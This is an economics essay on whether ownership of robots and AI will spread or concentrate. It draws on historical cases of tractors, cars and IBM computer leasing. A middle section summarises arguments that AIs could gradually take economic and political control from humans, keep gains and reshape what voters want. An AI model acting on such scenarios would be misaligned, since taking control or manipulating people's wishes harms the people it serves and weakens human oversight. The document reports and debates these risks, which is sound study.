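A small average share can still produce enormous fortunes. If AI produced gains of $10 trillion a year, 2.2% would be $220 billion, possibly divided among a few companies. Cafe Hayek's *Nordhaus on the sharing of the benefits of market driven innovation* (2014) uses the estimate to argue that innovation benefits people widely. It also suggests that entrepreneurs may accept poor average rewards because each hopes to be one of the rare big winners.

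The optimistic reading would be wrong if AI developers earned large profits for many years after rivals had time to copy them. Markups and profits in American business have grown since the 1970s, so innovators may already be keeping a larger share of the value they create.

### Value moves to whatever is scarce

When something becomes abundant, its price falls and buyers spend their money on whatever is still scarce. If AI makes good legal work cheap, a tenant can answer every document a landlord's lawyers send. The lawyers' work is then no longer scarce enough to command high fees, and time in front of a judge becomes the bottleneck. Some people who accept that AI will replace most workers still expect such shifts to break up existing fortunes, because today's capital may not be the kind that matters next.

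Garicano and Saa-Requejo think AI developers could lose out as the British company EMI did with the CT scanner, with the profits going instead to the firms that supply them and the firms that use their models. EMI invented the scanner in the early 1970s and spent the proceeds on trying to stay ahead of competitors, but by 1980 it needed a rescue.

The main suppliers make chips. In 2025, AI chips took up 9% of the output of one of Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's most advanced production lines, and they are forecast to take up 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Three companies dominate the supply of memory.

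For users of AI, the bottleneck is often their own organisation. A model can pick out suspicious tax returns, but the tax authority must justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal. From 2009, the United States spent $27 billion moving hospital records onto computers, and more than a decade later doctors were spending about half their day filling in those records. The firms that learn to reorganise their work could collect much of the value from AI.

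Whether this spreads ownership depends on who has what becomes scarce next. Many small firms have local knowledge and loyal customers, and would gain if these became the bottleneck. But chip factories and power stations are capital too, and very few companies can afford to build the most advanced chip factories. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the concentration among chip suppliers to last. They recommend that middle powers jointly fund an open-weight model slightly behind the best ones, so that no developer can corner the market for AI.

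Rich investors can also protect themselves by owning shares in many kinds of companies. If profits move from an AI developer to a chipmaker, a family with shares in both loses on one and gains on the other. The bottleneck argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that today's leading AI companies will own everything, but a weaker reason to doubt that today's richest households will. Those households would be affected only if bottlenecks moved to assets that investors cannot easily buy. The argument would look wrong if the same households stayed the richest as profits moved between industries, or if AI agents learned to reorganise businesses, so that reorganisation was no longer a bottleneck.

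### A machine that can switch tasks

Small owners often cannot keep a specialised machine busy. Suppose a workshop pays $6,000 a year for a robot, however many hours it works. If the robot can only sand tabletops and the workshop has 300 hours of sanding a year, each hour costs $20. If it can also pack orders, sweep up and load the van, and so works 2,000 hours a year, each hour costs $3.

A rental company that keeps the same robot busy for 4,000 hours a year pays $1.50 an hour. Its cost advantage over the workshop is $18.50 an hour when the robot has one skill, but only $1.50 when it has many. Delivery and booking costs could easily use up the smaller advantage.

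Figure makes a related case for humanoids. It argues that a single kind of robot can do millions of tasks in places designed for people, instead of millions of kinds each doing one task. Homes may suit humanoids less than Figure hopes, and Koetsier (2026) asks in *2035 Homes* whether a household will have one humanoid or ten specialised machines.

Specialised robots are well ahead of general-purpose ones so far. Mulgan (2026) writes in *Robots are questions as well as answers* that tens of millions of robots vacuum floors and mow lawns, but none can competently set or clear a table. He guesses that no more than 1% of the world's households own a robot of any kind. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla is still struggling with Optimus's hands, durability and AI, and now aims to deliver it to outside customers in late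 2027, starting with businesses.

The argument holds only if a robot can switch between tasks reliably without an expert to set it up, and its owner has enough work for it. Versatility also helps rental companies, which could send a robot to an orchard one day and a warehouse the next. Owning a robot has a clearer advantage over renting when everyone needs help at once. If most households want dinner cooked at seven, a rental company needs nearly as many robots as there are households, and sharing saves little. The case for small owners would be much weaker if privately owned robots stood idle most of the day while rented ones were easy to get at short notice.

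It is already weaker for AI agents. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* reports that in February 2026 Alibaba released an open-weight model that can run on a secondhand graphics card costing about $2,000. A person can own such a card, but it will sit unused whenever they have no work for it. A data centre can switch its chips to another customer within seconds, perhaps in another time zone, without having to deliver a robot.

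## The case that title to the machines will not decide who benefits

Most people in the debate assume that owners will get the benefits, whether they expect ownership of robots and AI agents to spread or to concentrate. Some writers doubt this. A few think people without robots could live very well because the robots' work would be cheap. Others think even the owners may lose out, because AIs could come to run the economy while humans still hold the legal titles.

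### Cheap services for people who own no machines

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), Ben Thompson asks whether owning the robots matters "if every material desire is already met". He reasons that if machines can do every job, they can do those jobs for everyone. A family that pays a few dollars for a robot to cook its meals and mend its roof may not care that a company owns the robot.

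Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, compared AI with electricity and social media in a conversation with Patel, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026). New York's power company is a monopoly, but most of the gains from electricity went to the people and firms that used it. With social media, the platforms kept the gains. Imas thinks open-weight models could make AI more like electricity. If open-weight models stay six to nine months behind the best models, everyone will soon have access to whatever the best models can do.

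Competition among AI models alone doesn't guarantee customers low prices, because a robot also needs a body, chips and power. If one company controlled the supply of any of these, it could keep prices high. Regulators can sometimes limit prices where there is no competition, as they do with electricity monopolies.

Customers also need an income. Zvi points out that however far prices fall, people with no wages and too little capital would starve. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work, and finds that wages approach the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. If an AI could do a year of a bookkeeper's work with $300 of computing, the bookkeeper would earn about $300 a year. Humans may keep doing some work in this model, but labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

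### Work that people want from other people

Customers might still pay well for a job if they want a human to do it. Imas calls such goods and services the relational sector. It includes ballet and parts of ordinary jobs. An AI might read a patient's scans and fill in the insurance forms, while the patient pays extra for a doctor to explain the diagnosis in person. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas gives the example of Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop.

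A few billion people could earn much of the world's income even when robots far outnumber them, if spending on machine-made goods is low enough. That spending depends on how much more of these goods people buy as prices fall. If prices fall by 90% and people buy three times as much, they spend 70% less on these goods than before and have more left for human services. If they instead buy 30 times as much, they spend three times as much as before.

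Food is a good that people soon have enough of. Thompson notes that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and only about 1% did two centuries later, although food had become abundant. Similarly, the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, but Patel cites work by the economist Chad Jones showing that computing's share of spending has fallen. Better AI could therefore take a smaller share of spending even as people use far more of it.

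That isn't yet happening with AI chips. Patel observed in June 2026 that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although much better chips had come out since. Smarter models had made each hour of computing more valuable.

Imas bases his case for human services partly on how spending changes as people get richer. He cites Diego Comin and colleagues, who attribute over 75% of the historical shift between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being one of a kind added 44% to the value of a print by a human artist, but only 21% to one made with AI.

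These findings suggest that some people prefer human work, but we can't tell from them how much income that preference would support. Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in care, education, hospitality and similar fields. People may do many of those jobs mainly because machines can't yet do them. Imas says economists lack the data to separate such jobs from those in which customers would pay extra for a person.

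Trammell's main objection is that technology also creates new things to buy. An economist in medieval Mongolia might have predicted that people would tire of horses, yoghurt and tents, and spend their growing wealth on singers. Instead, people invented cars, phones and air travel, and the share of income spent on singers stayed negligible. In a reply to Imas's essay, Trammell adds that rich people have spent relatively more on human services since the Dark Ages, yet a society hundreds of times richer still spends almost nothing on human performers. So what today's billionaires buy is a poor guide to what ordinary people will buy once they are equally rich.

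Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and argues only that it will remain substantial.

The outcome also depends on how much owners invest. Suppose people spend a fraction h of their consumption on services that use only human labour, while machines make everything else, including new machines. If the economy invests a fraction s of its income, then:

Labour share = h × (1 − s)

If h is 50% and s is 20%, workers get 40% of national income. If owners reinvest so much that s rises to 80%, workers get 10%, even though consumers like human services as much as before. The economy will move toward the second case if persistent savers end up with most of the wealth, as Trammell expects. Imas replies that most people accumulate wealth to win admiration and eventually spend it. He admits that a few people who never spend it could change the result if wealth were very concentrated.

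### How owners could lose control of what they own

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that humans can't count on living off an AI economy by owning its capital. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital, chiefly farmland, and controlled politics, so they were well placed to finance the factories and railways. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had lost most of their importance, even in many countries where the change was peaceful.

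Landowners lost ground partly because the most profitable capital was new. Factories earned much more than land, and an industrialist could start with a small loan and build a huge business by reinvesting the profits. A landowner could in principle have bought a share of everything, but most of the growth came from firms that did not exist at the start. Even now, no fund can buy a stake in every start-up. Trammell is less worried, partly because he expects the main AI developers to list their shares.

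Owners also struggle to profit from what they don't understand. A feudal landlord knew what a field would yield and could charge a tenant nearly all of the surplus. But the landlord had little idea what a steel mill on that field would earn, so the mill's owner paid an ordinary rent and kept the rest. Millidge expects human investors to have the same problem when AIs work in unfamiliar industries, which could let the AIs keep some of the gains and reinvest them.

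Suppose humans own everything at first, and each time the economy doubles, AIs keep half the gains on human-owned capital and all the gains on their own. After one doubling, humans own 75% of the economy. After ten, they own less than 6% of an economy about 1,000 times larger, which makes them 58 times as rich as at the start. If AIs kept only 1% of the gains on human-owned capital, humans would still own 95% after ten doublings. The human share therefore depends heavily on the fraction of these gains that AIs keep, and nobody has a good estimate of that fraction.

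Owners could lose control before they lost their wealth. Shareholders already find it hard to supervise managers, who know much more about the business and have more reason to pay attention to it. AI managers would know even more and make decisions faster than the owners could follow. The owners would keep legal rights of residual control, but would rarely know when or how to use them.

The history of the aristocracy supports only part of this argument. Landowners lost out to other people, who could own property and go to court. AIs could take the industrialists' place only if they could hold wealth themselves, or if they controlled companies so fully that the formal owner didn't matter. Millidge sees little commercial reason to build AIs that act independently of people. He thinks such AIs could arise from mistakes, from deliberate acts by hostile people, or from companies gradually giving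 AIs more freedom. He expects human living standards to rise during the change, which could take decades or centuries. He also expects people to keep their political power longer than their economic power.

### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to governments. They think institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't work without them. States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so even autocracies have reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments needed an educated population, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

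A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to respond to its citizens. Those companies could also spend their profits lobbying for more automation, which would further reduce citizens' influence.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain rich but lose influence over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The second possibility seriously weakens the view that cheap services are enough, because a family might have unlimited films and medical advice for almost nothing and still be unable to afford the land needed to grow its food.

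Shares in AI companies would not necessarily protect that family. Kulveit argues in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) that a property right is often a row in a database that a state or company runs, and that it ultimately depends on the state's willingness to use force. Kulveit adds that AIs might change what people want as easily as parents change the wishes of a five-year-old. Voters could then lose much of their independent judgement while still having the vote.

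Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible chain of events without estimating how likely it is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. If mass unemployment led to unrest or strict limits on AI, the process might stop well before people lost control.

### Whether democracy could survive without labour's leverage

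Even if goods were cheap, a few people who controlled most machines could threaten everyone else. For example, someone with a vast fleet of self-replicating drones could put pressure on a government. Trammell and Ho (2026) suggest in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that such concentrated control may be a negative externality, a harm to people outside the transaction.

A government could also take control of the machines. Patel worries that a few dominant AI developers would be an easy target, and cites the American government's threat to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry, against Anthropic. More competition would reduce that risk, but Trammell warns that it could make developers less willing to slow down for safety. He suggests that a leading company with many shareholders could spread the profits without increasing competition.

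The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that democracy spread because industrialisation gave power to workers who could organise. On this view, automation could take democracy away again. Trammell and Patel disagree, arguing that people can get power from being able to destroy things, even if nobody needs them to produce anything. AI may increase this kind of power, for example by making it easier to engineer a virus. Trammell and Patel don't want citizens to blackmail the rich with viruses, but think some milder arrangement could give everyone enough power to demand a say. They compare this to people going to the gym, rather than returning to manual labour, once work no longer kept them fit.

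According to Zvi, Kulveit replies that humans' share of useful capacity for violence would also fall to zero, so their threats would be ineffective and they would lose control of the state too. This depends largely on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. But even if attackers have the advantage, destructive power is a poor replacement for a strike, because releasing a contagious virus can't be kept small or called off after a day the way a strike can.

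Trammell and Ho offer a better reason for hope. They think the pessimistic view may be "too fatalistic", because every developed country already supports many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. Each rich taxpayer keeps paying because the others support a legal system that punishes anyone who stops. The same arrangement could, in principle, continue when nobody's labour is worth much.

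This is encouraging, but the states that now support the elderly still depend on workers, many of whom have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a shock could upset such an arrangement. Imas also worries that if people can't work and depend on a basic income from the government, whoever wins office can cut it off. He sees an advantage in giving them capital of their own, one of several proposals that differ in how much control over machines they give citizens.

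### Questions of evidence and questions of value

Researchers can measure how much extra patients will pay for a human nurse, how far open-weight models lag behind the best ones, and how much profit AI developers keep. They can't yet observe a state that doesn't need its citizens' labour, so the dispute about democracy relies much more on theory.

Even if everyone made the same forecast, people would still disagree about other things, such as whether living comfortably is enough. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if the wealth of American billionaires grew about 70,000-fold, 1% of it could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. Zvi cites a *Nature* review of earlier research, which found that economic inequality does not in itself mean worse well-being or mental health. Someone who cares only about comfort might therefore accept extreme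 inequality if the transfers were secure.

Thompson thinks people care more about how they compare with others than about how much they have. He says Trammell and Patel assume that envy will survive abundance but ignore the desire for human company, which would give people work. His argument fairly answers concerns about envy, but it doesn't address concerns about power.

People also disagree about whether humans should stay in charge. Kulveit and colleagues consider humanity losing the ability to direct the world's resources an enormous loss, even if nobody's quality of life falls. A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong finds a peaceful handover to AIs much less troubling if they deserve control of the future as much as human children do. The commenter points out that aristocrats might have kept their power for a few more decades by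 holding back the Industrial Revolution. But industrialisation greatly benefited other people, and a handover to AIs would be comparable only if the AIs had lives that mattered morally.

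## How tractors and cars came to be owned by millions

Cars and farm tractors are the best-recorded examples of machines that went from a few owners to millions. Of the two, the tractor is more like a working robot, because farmers bought it to earn a living. Economic historians know roughly when people acquired these machines but disagree about why ownership spread at the pace it did.

### How quickly farmers bought tractors

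*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) traces how tractors spread across American farms between 1910 and 1960. It compiles data for 48 states and eight years on the share of farms with a tractor, cropland per farm, farm wages, fuel prices, and the yearly cost of land and of a tractor. The table shows the share of farms with a tractor nationwide, in the western Midwest (from Minnesota and Missouri to the Dakotas and Kansas), and in four southern states (Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi).

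| Year | United States | Western Midwest | Four southern states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | 8.4% | 0.5% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 26.5% | 2.1% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 44.7% | 3.6% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 71.8% | 18.8% |
| 1959 | 72.3% | 88.0% | 47.2% |
| 1969 | 80.8% | 88.0% | 70.7% |

For decades, a minority of farms had most of the machine power. In 1940, tractors supplied 65% of the pulling power on American farms and horses and mules supplied the rest, but fewer than a quarter of farms had a tractor. Tractors were more common on larger farms. More than three-quarters of farms that produced between $6,000 and $9,999 of output a year had one.

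### The break-even farm

A tractor costs money even when it stands in a shed, because the farmer still pays interest on the loan and the machine still ages. Economic historians have therefore tried to calculate how large a farm must be before a tractor is cheaper than horses:

Break-even acreage = fixed cost per year / saving per acre

If a tractor has fixed costs of $200 a year and saves $2 an acre, it pays for itself on farms of more than 100 acres. In *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity*, Sally Clarke (1991) made a much more detailed calculation of this kind for the Corn Belt, the corn-growing region around Iowa and Illinois. She concluded that nearly twice as many farmers there should have bought tractors in the 1920s as did.

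A cheaper tractor lowers the farm size at which buying one breaks even. In January 1922, Henry Ford cut the price of the Fordson, a small mass-produced tractor, from $625 to $395. If fixed costs fell in the same proportion, the break-even farm in the example would shrink from 100 acres to 63. The economic historian William White writes that International Harvester was Ford's only large competitor to match the cut, and that both firms' sales boomed for the rest of the decade.

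A farmer with 60 acres could also make a tractor pay by ploughing another 40 for the neighbours. In studies from 1915 to 1922, at least 40% of tractors did some paid work on other farms, and owners with small farms were the most likely to offer it. Contract work helped some small farmers own a tractor and allowed others to manage without one. By 1940, 24% of farms had neither a tractor nor a draft animal, a larger share than in the 1920s. Olmstead and Rhode think the growth of professional contractors probably explains much of the increase.

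The break-even calculation is seriously flawed because it treats farm size as fixed. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the farmers who found their tractors profitable had taken on more land, an average of about 120 acres each. Historians also disagree about whether tractors had higher fixed costs than horses, which had to be fed even when they weren't working.

Olmstead and Rhode therefore jointly estimated the effects of farm size and tractor ownership on each other. They found that 10% more cropland per farm raised the odds of having a tractor by about 8%, and that tractors made farms larger. But the growth of farms explained only about 8% of the tractor's spread between 1920 and 1960. The falling price of tractors and fuel relative to wages explained another 22%. Most of the rest came from changes over time that they could not separate in the data, such as better designs and farmers'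 growing familiarity with tractors.

### A tractor for more jobs

Gross (2017) argues in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that historians have paid too much attention to how many people used a technology and too little to how many uses it had. Early tractors were good at ploughing and pulling grain harvesters, but they couldn't drive through a field of growing corn without crushing it. According to a 1922 study that Gross cites, they could do 77% of the field operations for common grains but only 38% of those for row crops such as corn. A corn farmer who bought a tractor still needed four to six horses for the remaining work, while five or six horses could run the whole farm without a tractor.

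International Harvester solved this problem with the Farmall, which it began selling commercially in 1925. The Farmall stood high off the ground and had adjustable wheels, so it could plough, cultivate and harvest both corn and wheat. The company's executives voted to stop funding the project in 1921, and it survived only because the firm's president had set aside a special fund.

Gross tested the effect of this change across about 1,000 Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, tractor ownership rose by about four percentage points more for every additional ten percentage points of a county's farmland planted in wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s, after general-purpose tractors came on the market, the pattern reversed and the corn counties caught up. Differences in farm size, mortgage debt and distance from dealers did not explain these patterns. Gross estimates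 that if the early tractors had suited corn as well as wheat, about 26% more Midwestern farms would have had one by 1930.

This is good evidence for the earlier argument that a machine that can switch tasks suits small owners better. Size also mattered. White credits a smaller general-purpose tractor, which International Harvester began selling in 1934, with starting the tractor's spread in the South. It was about the right size for a farmer replacing a single horse or mule.

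### Wages, quality and the price of horses

Better tractors only partly explain why so many farmers waited until the 1940s. Manuelli and Seshadri tested whether the delay was a mistake in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*. In their model, farmers choose the cheapest mix of tractors, horses and workers, and aren't held back by ignorance or lack of credit. The model still reproduces the slow spread of the tractor, so farmers may have had good reason to wait.

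The spread of tractors depended partly on their quality and partly on farm wages. By Manuelli and Seshadri's index, the average new tractor became more than twice as good between 1920 and 1955. Wages mattered because horses needed more human work than tractors did. Real farm wages halved in the early 1930s and doubled in the 1940s. When Manuelli and Seshadri hold wages at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s.

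Rising wages encouraged farmers to buy machines that saved labour. Robots might instead push wages down as they spread. Employers would then have less reason to replace the remaining workers, and households would have less money to buy robots of their own.

Historians disagree about how much falling horse prices slowed the spread of tractors. Between 1915 and 1925, as tractors spread, the price of a grown horse fell by more than half after inflation. Olmstead and Rhode argue that cheap horses delayed the tractor, especially in the South. They found records of Caterpillar dealers in California who accepted horses as part payment for tractors and shipped the horses to southern buyers. Manuelli and Seshadri find that horse prices made hardly any difference, because the purchase price was a small part of the cost of working a horse. But wages make up most of the cost of employing a worker, so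 a fall in wages could delay robots more than the fall in horse prices delayed tractors.

Manuelli and Seshadri's model can't explain why farmers owned their tractors, because it assumes that anyone can rent one at a fair price whenever they want. In practice, neighbouring farms needed ploughing in the same few weeks, and a farmer who waited for a contractor might plant late and harvest less. Government studies from the period found that a main attraction of the tractor was that it let farmers work on time without relying on hired help.

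### More tractors, fewer farmers

By 1969, four out of five American farms had a tractor, but there were far fewer farms than in 1920. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that the country would have had at least 956,000 more farms in 1960 without the tractor.

The estimate starts with the labour that tractors saved. By 1960 this was at least 3.44 billion hours of farm work a year, including time once spent looking after horses. At 2,000 hours a year per worker, that is the work of 1.72 million people. Farms in 1960 had about 1.8 workers each, counting family members, so these workers would have staffed about 956,000 farms. This assumes that each farm would have had the same number of workers without tractors, which seems reasonable because the number stayed between 1.7 and 2.1 from 1910 to 1960.

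These figures imply that about 3.9 million farms were left in 1960. If we add back the 956,000 missing farms and count them all as having no tractor, the share with a tractor drops from 72% to about 58%. Ownership still spread widely, but the usual figures overstate how widely because they leave out families who had stopped farming.

The remaining farms were also larger. The average farm in 1960 had 297 acres, and Olmstead and Rhode calculate that it would have had 239 without the tractor. New harvesting machines and other changes also helped farms grow.

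Many of the people who left farming found work in growing cities. White estimates that the United States would have been almost 10% poorer in 1955 without the tractor, largely because it freed these workers to produce other things. Workers replaced by robots might not find other work as these farmers did if robots could also do the new jobs.

People who farmed someone else's land had less chance to benefit from owning tractors. *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s* (Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen, 2005) reviews research on the cotton-growing South, where many families paid their rent with a share of the crop. Landlords who brought in tractors charged these tenants for using them or gave them a smaller share of the crop. From 1933, the federal government also paid farms to grow less of certain crops. Landowners gained directly from these payments, while tenants and labourers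 may have lost work because landowners needed fewer of them.

### How households paid for cars

Until the 1910s, manufacturers built cars to order, mostly for well-off people who paid in cash. Assembly lines made cars much cheaper to produce, but factories had to run all year to keep costs down. Most people bought cars in spring, and dealers couldn't afford to fill their yards with unsold cars every winter.

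Olney (1989), in *Credit as a Production-Smoothing Device*, found that manufacturers originally set up finance companies to lend dealers the money to take cars in the slow months. The companies also financed customers, who made a down payment and paid the rest in monthly instalments. General Motors founded its finance company in 1919, and its annual reports gradually shifted emphasis from dealer loans to customer loans.

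Americans bought about 1.7 million new and used cars on instalments in 1919 and 5.0 million in 1925. If no household bought more than one car a year, 7% of households bought one this way in 1919 and over 18% did in 1925.

Credit was expensive. In one of Olney's examples, a buyer borrows $420 at an annual rate of 34.4% and repays $48.90 a month for ten months, a total of $69 in interest. Reyes and Headworth's *Credit Cars* cites an estimate from Muncie, Indiana, in the mid-1920s that a worker earning $35 a week often planned to spend one week's pay each month on the car.

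Many banks refused to make car loans, and Henry Ford publicly condemned such lending. Sellers were willing to offer credit because they kept the legal title until the buyer had paid in full. If the buyer missed a payment, the seller could take the car back and keep everything the buyer had paid. So in the 1920s, many households that seemed to own a car did not yet have legal title to it.

Ford's share of the car market fell from 50% in 1921 to less than 20% in 1928, the year the company began offering its own instalment plans. Reyes and Headworth attribute General Motors' gains largely to credit, which helped it sell cars that cost more than Ford's. Credit can't have been the only reason, since Ford was also replacing an ageing model. But the episode suggests that a low price alone did not reach every buyer who could afford monthly payments.

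Repossession was useful to lenders only because they could resell the car. Used cars already made up 37% of cars sold in 1919, and buyers paid for nearly half of them in instalments. The resale market also let poorer households start with a cheaper car and richer ones recover part of what they had spent. Robots might be worse security for a loan if their makers could use software to restrict resale, as software locks already restrict repairs on some modern tractors.

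### Roads and the spread of car ownership

A family that bought a car could drive it on public roads. *The Big Change* (Allen, 1952) describes how governments paved more and more roads once road spending no longer looked like a favour to the rich, while private garages and filling stations multiplied. Car registrations rose from less than 2.5 million in 1915 to more than 26 million in 1930. It is hard to tell how much of this growth the roads caused, because more drivers also meant more voters who wanted better roads.

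Registrations don't show how many households had a car, since some had several. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Household Vehicle Ownership* (2015), 78.5% of American households had at least one vehicle in 1960 and 90.9% had one in 2010. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Percentage of Households by Number of Vehicles, 1960-2020* puts the figure for 2020 at 91.5%. The share with two or more rose from 22% in 1960 to 59% in 2020. So a larger share of households came to own cars, and a larger share owned several, but the number of households didn't fall as the number of farms did. Most families used their cars to get around rather than to compete with other families, so families that bought more cars didn't put others out of business.

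### Whether public credit spread the tractor

If credit helped people buy cars, cheap public loans might help people buy robots. The New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's Depression-era programme of relief and reform, provides a test because it greatly expanded federal lending to farmers from 1933.

Even during the Depression, the share of Corn Belt farmers with a tractor rose from 25% to 40%. Clarke credits two New Deal agencies for the rise and argues that farmers had held off buying tractors in the 1920s because they couldn't easily finance such a large purchase.

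Gross doubts this explanation. Farmers in the Dakotas led the country in buying tractors during the 1920s, although many were losing their farms to lenders. Before 1930, about 80% of Midwestern farms had a car but only 25% had a tractor, which suggests that many farmers could pay for a machine if they wanted it enough. Ford and International Harvester also offered customers credit.

Fishback and colleagues compared how tractor numbers grew in counties that received different amounts of New Deal money. A simple comparison could mislead, because the government sent more money to areas in distress and farmers chose whether to apply for loans. The researchers tried to correct for this by using political influences on where the money went. They reported in a 2005 conference draft that federal farm loans increased the number of tractors, as did spending on relief and public works. Paying farmers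 to grow less also seemed to increase the number, but that estimate was less precise.

Credit and design probably both mattered. Gross's results show that a loan would have done little for a corn farmer until tractors could work in corn. After that, cheaper loans would have helped more farmers buy one.

Over a longer period, public credit helped some farmers buy out others. Clarke (1992), in *"Innovation" in U.S. Agriculture*, describes how federal lenders offered mortgages at 3.5–4% over 30 to 40 years, which pushed banks and insurance companies to improve their own terms. Only one farm loan in 12 ran for more than ten years in the 1920s, but half of mortgages did after the Second World War. The government also supported crop prices, which made it safer to borrow.

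Farmers used this credit to buy land as well as machinery, and their total debt, adjusted for inflation, tripled between 1940 and 1970. A quarter of all farms disappeared in the 1950s and another quarter in the 1960s. Few of these families went bankrupt. Lenders foreclosed on about two farms in a thousand each year, while owners voluntarily sold about 30 in a thousand. Small farms often earned too little to pay for more land or machinery, but land prices were rising, so their owners could sell at a profit.

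Cheap loans for robots could work the same way. They would help a small firm buy its first robot, but could help a large competitor even more if it could borrow enough to buy a thousand. People who sold farmland at least had an asset that had gained value, while a small robot owner who was forced out might have only a few ageing machines to sell.

### Why the owner was usually the driver

Tractor ownership spread even as production became concentrated in a few companies, so competition among many makers can't fully explain it. The United States had 186 tractor makers in 1921, and about two-thirds of them had left the business by 1924. The eight largest farm-equipment companies raised their share of wheeled tractor sales from 26% in 1921 to 96% in 1929, and International Harvester alone had 60%. When farmers' incomes collapsed after 1929, the makers hardly cut their prices. This slowed the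 spread of tractors but didn't stop it, because the remaining companies still made their money by selling tractors to farmers.

An ordinary buyer could pay off a tractor or car within a few years. Lenders could repossess and resell them, and a single household had enough use for one. Both also needed a human operator, a condition that autonomous robots and AI agents would remove.

Between 1910 and 1960, the pulling power on American farms rose more than fourfold, but the number of workers per farm hardly changed. Olmstead and Rhode think this supports the view that farms stay small because hired workers are hard to supervise. A company with 1,000 tractors would have needed 1,000 drivers and managers to check their work across miles of fields. A family that drove its own tractor kept the proceeds, so it had good reason to work carefully without supervision. If tractors had driven themselves,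 the company could have expanded without hiring drivers, and the family would have lost one of its main advantages.

Owning a car is cheaper than taking taxis for anyone who travels often, even though the car is parked for most of the day. A taxi fare has to cover the driver's wages, while people who drive themselves pay nothing for their own time. A self-driving taxi would have no driver to pay, so many more people might find it cheaper to hire a car than to own one.

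## How computing moved from rented mainframes to personal computers to the cloud

Farmers could buy tractors from the start, but IBM would only rent out the best office machines of the early twentieth century. Computing later moved from renting to ownership as personal computers reached most American homes. It has since moved partly back. People still own their laptops and phones, but companies now rent much of their most productive computing from a few very large firms.

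### IBM and the 1956 decree

In 1952, IBM had about 90% of American sales of tabulating machines, which sorted and added up information stored as holes in cards. The government sued IBM that year for monopolising the industry. It alleged, among other things, that leasing protected IBM's new machines from competition with used ones, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum In Support Of Joint Motion To Modify The 1956 Final Judgment* (1996). Waldman supported this explanation with a formal model in *Eliminating the Market for Secondhand Goods* (1997).

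The two sides settled in January 1956 through a consent decree, a court order that both accept without a trial. By then computers were replacing tabulating machines, and IBM had begun leasing computers too. The decree covered both kinds of machine because government lawyers feared that a decree without computers would be "obsolete before it is operative", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Preliminary Statement of Issues* (1995).

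Trade Regulation Reporter's *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956) reprints the terms. IBM had to offer its standard machines for sale at prices in reasonable proportion to the rent. For 18 months, customers could also buy the machines they were renting. The maximum price fell by 10% of the new price for each year of the machine's age, so a machine that cost $100,000 new could cost no more than $60,000 after four years. IBM had to pay its sales staff at least as much for a sale as for a lease. For ten years, it couldn't hold customers to a standard lease for much more than a year.

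Other terms limited IBM's control over the machines. IBM could no longer make customers reveal what they used a machine for, forbid buyers to alter it, or require buyers to use its repair service. It also had to sell spare parts and supply its repair manuals to owners and independent repairers. Buyers therefore got most of the rights of ownership along with the legal title.

The government's main aim was to create a market in used computers, but most customers went on renting. In the late 1960s, new companies bought IBM's computers and leased them out for less than IBM charged, according to the Computer History Museum. The government had not expected this. Some ownership passed from IBM to these leasing companies, but the businesses that used the machines still rented them. IBM responded in 1971, five years after the decree's limit on long leases expired, by dropping its charges for extra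 shifts for customers who agreed to a fixed term.

Renting let customers return a computer when a better one came out. In the 1960s, General Electric designed a computer to replace one of IBM's scientific lines, whose users could often end their leases at short notice. A General Electric engineering manager estimated that 10–20% of those users switched to the new machine.

Crandall and Elzinga (2002), in *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, found no evidence that the decree made the computer industry more competitive. IBM's share of installed computers rose steadily after 1955, and by 1961 it had about two-thirds of the American market, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM System/360*. Crandall and Elzinga acknowledge that any effect on prices would be hard to detect because the technology was changing so quickly. Both economists had advised Microsoft on antitrust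 matters, which may have made them more skeptical of such remedies.

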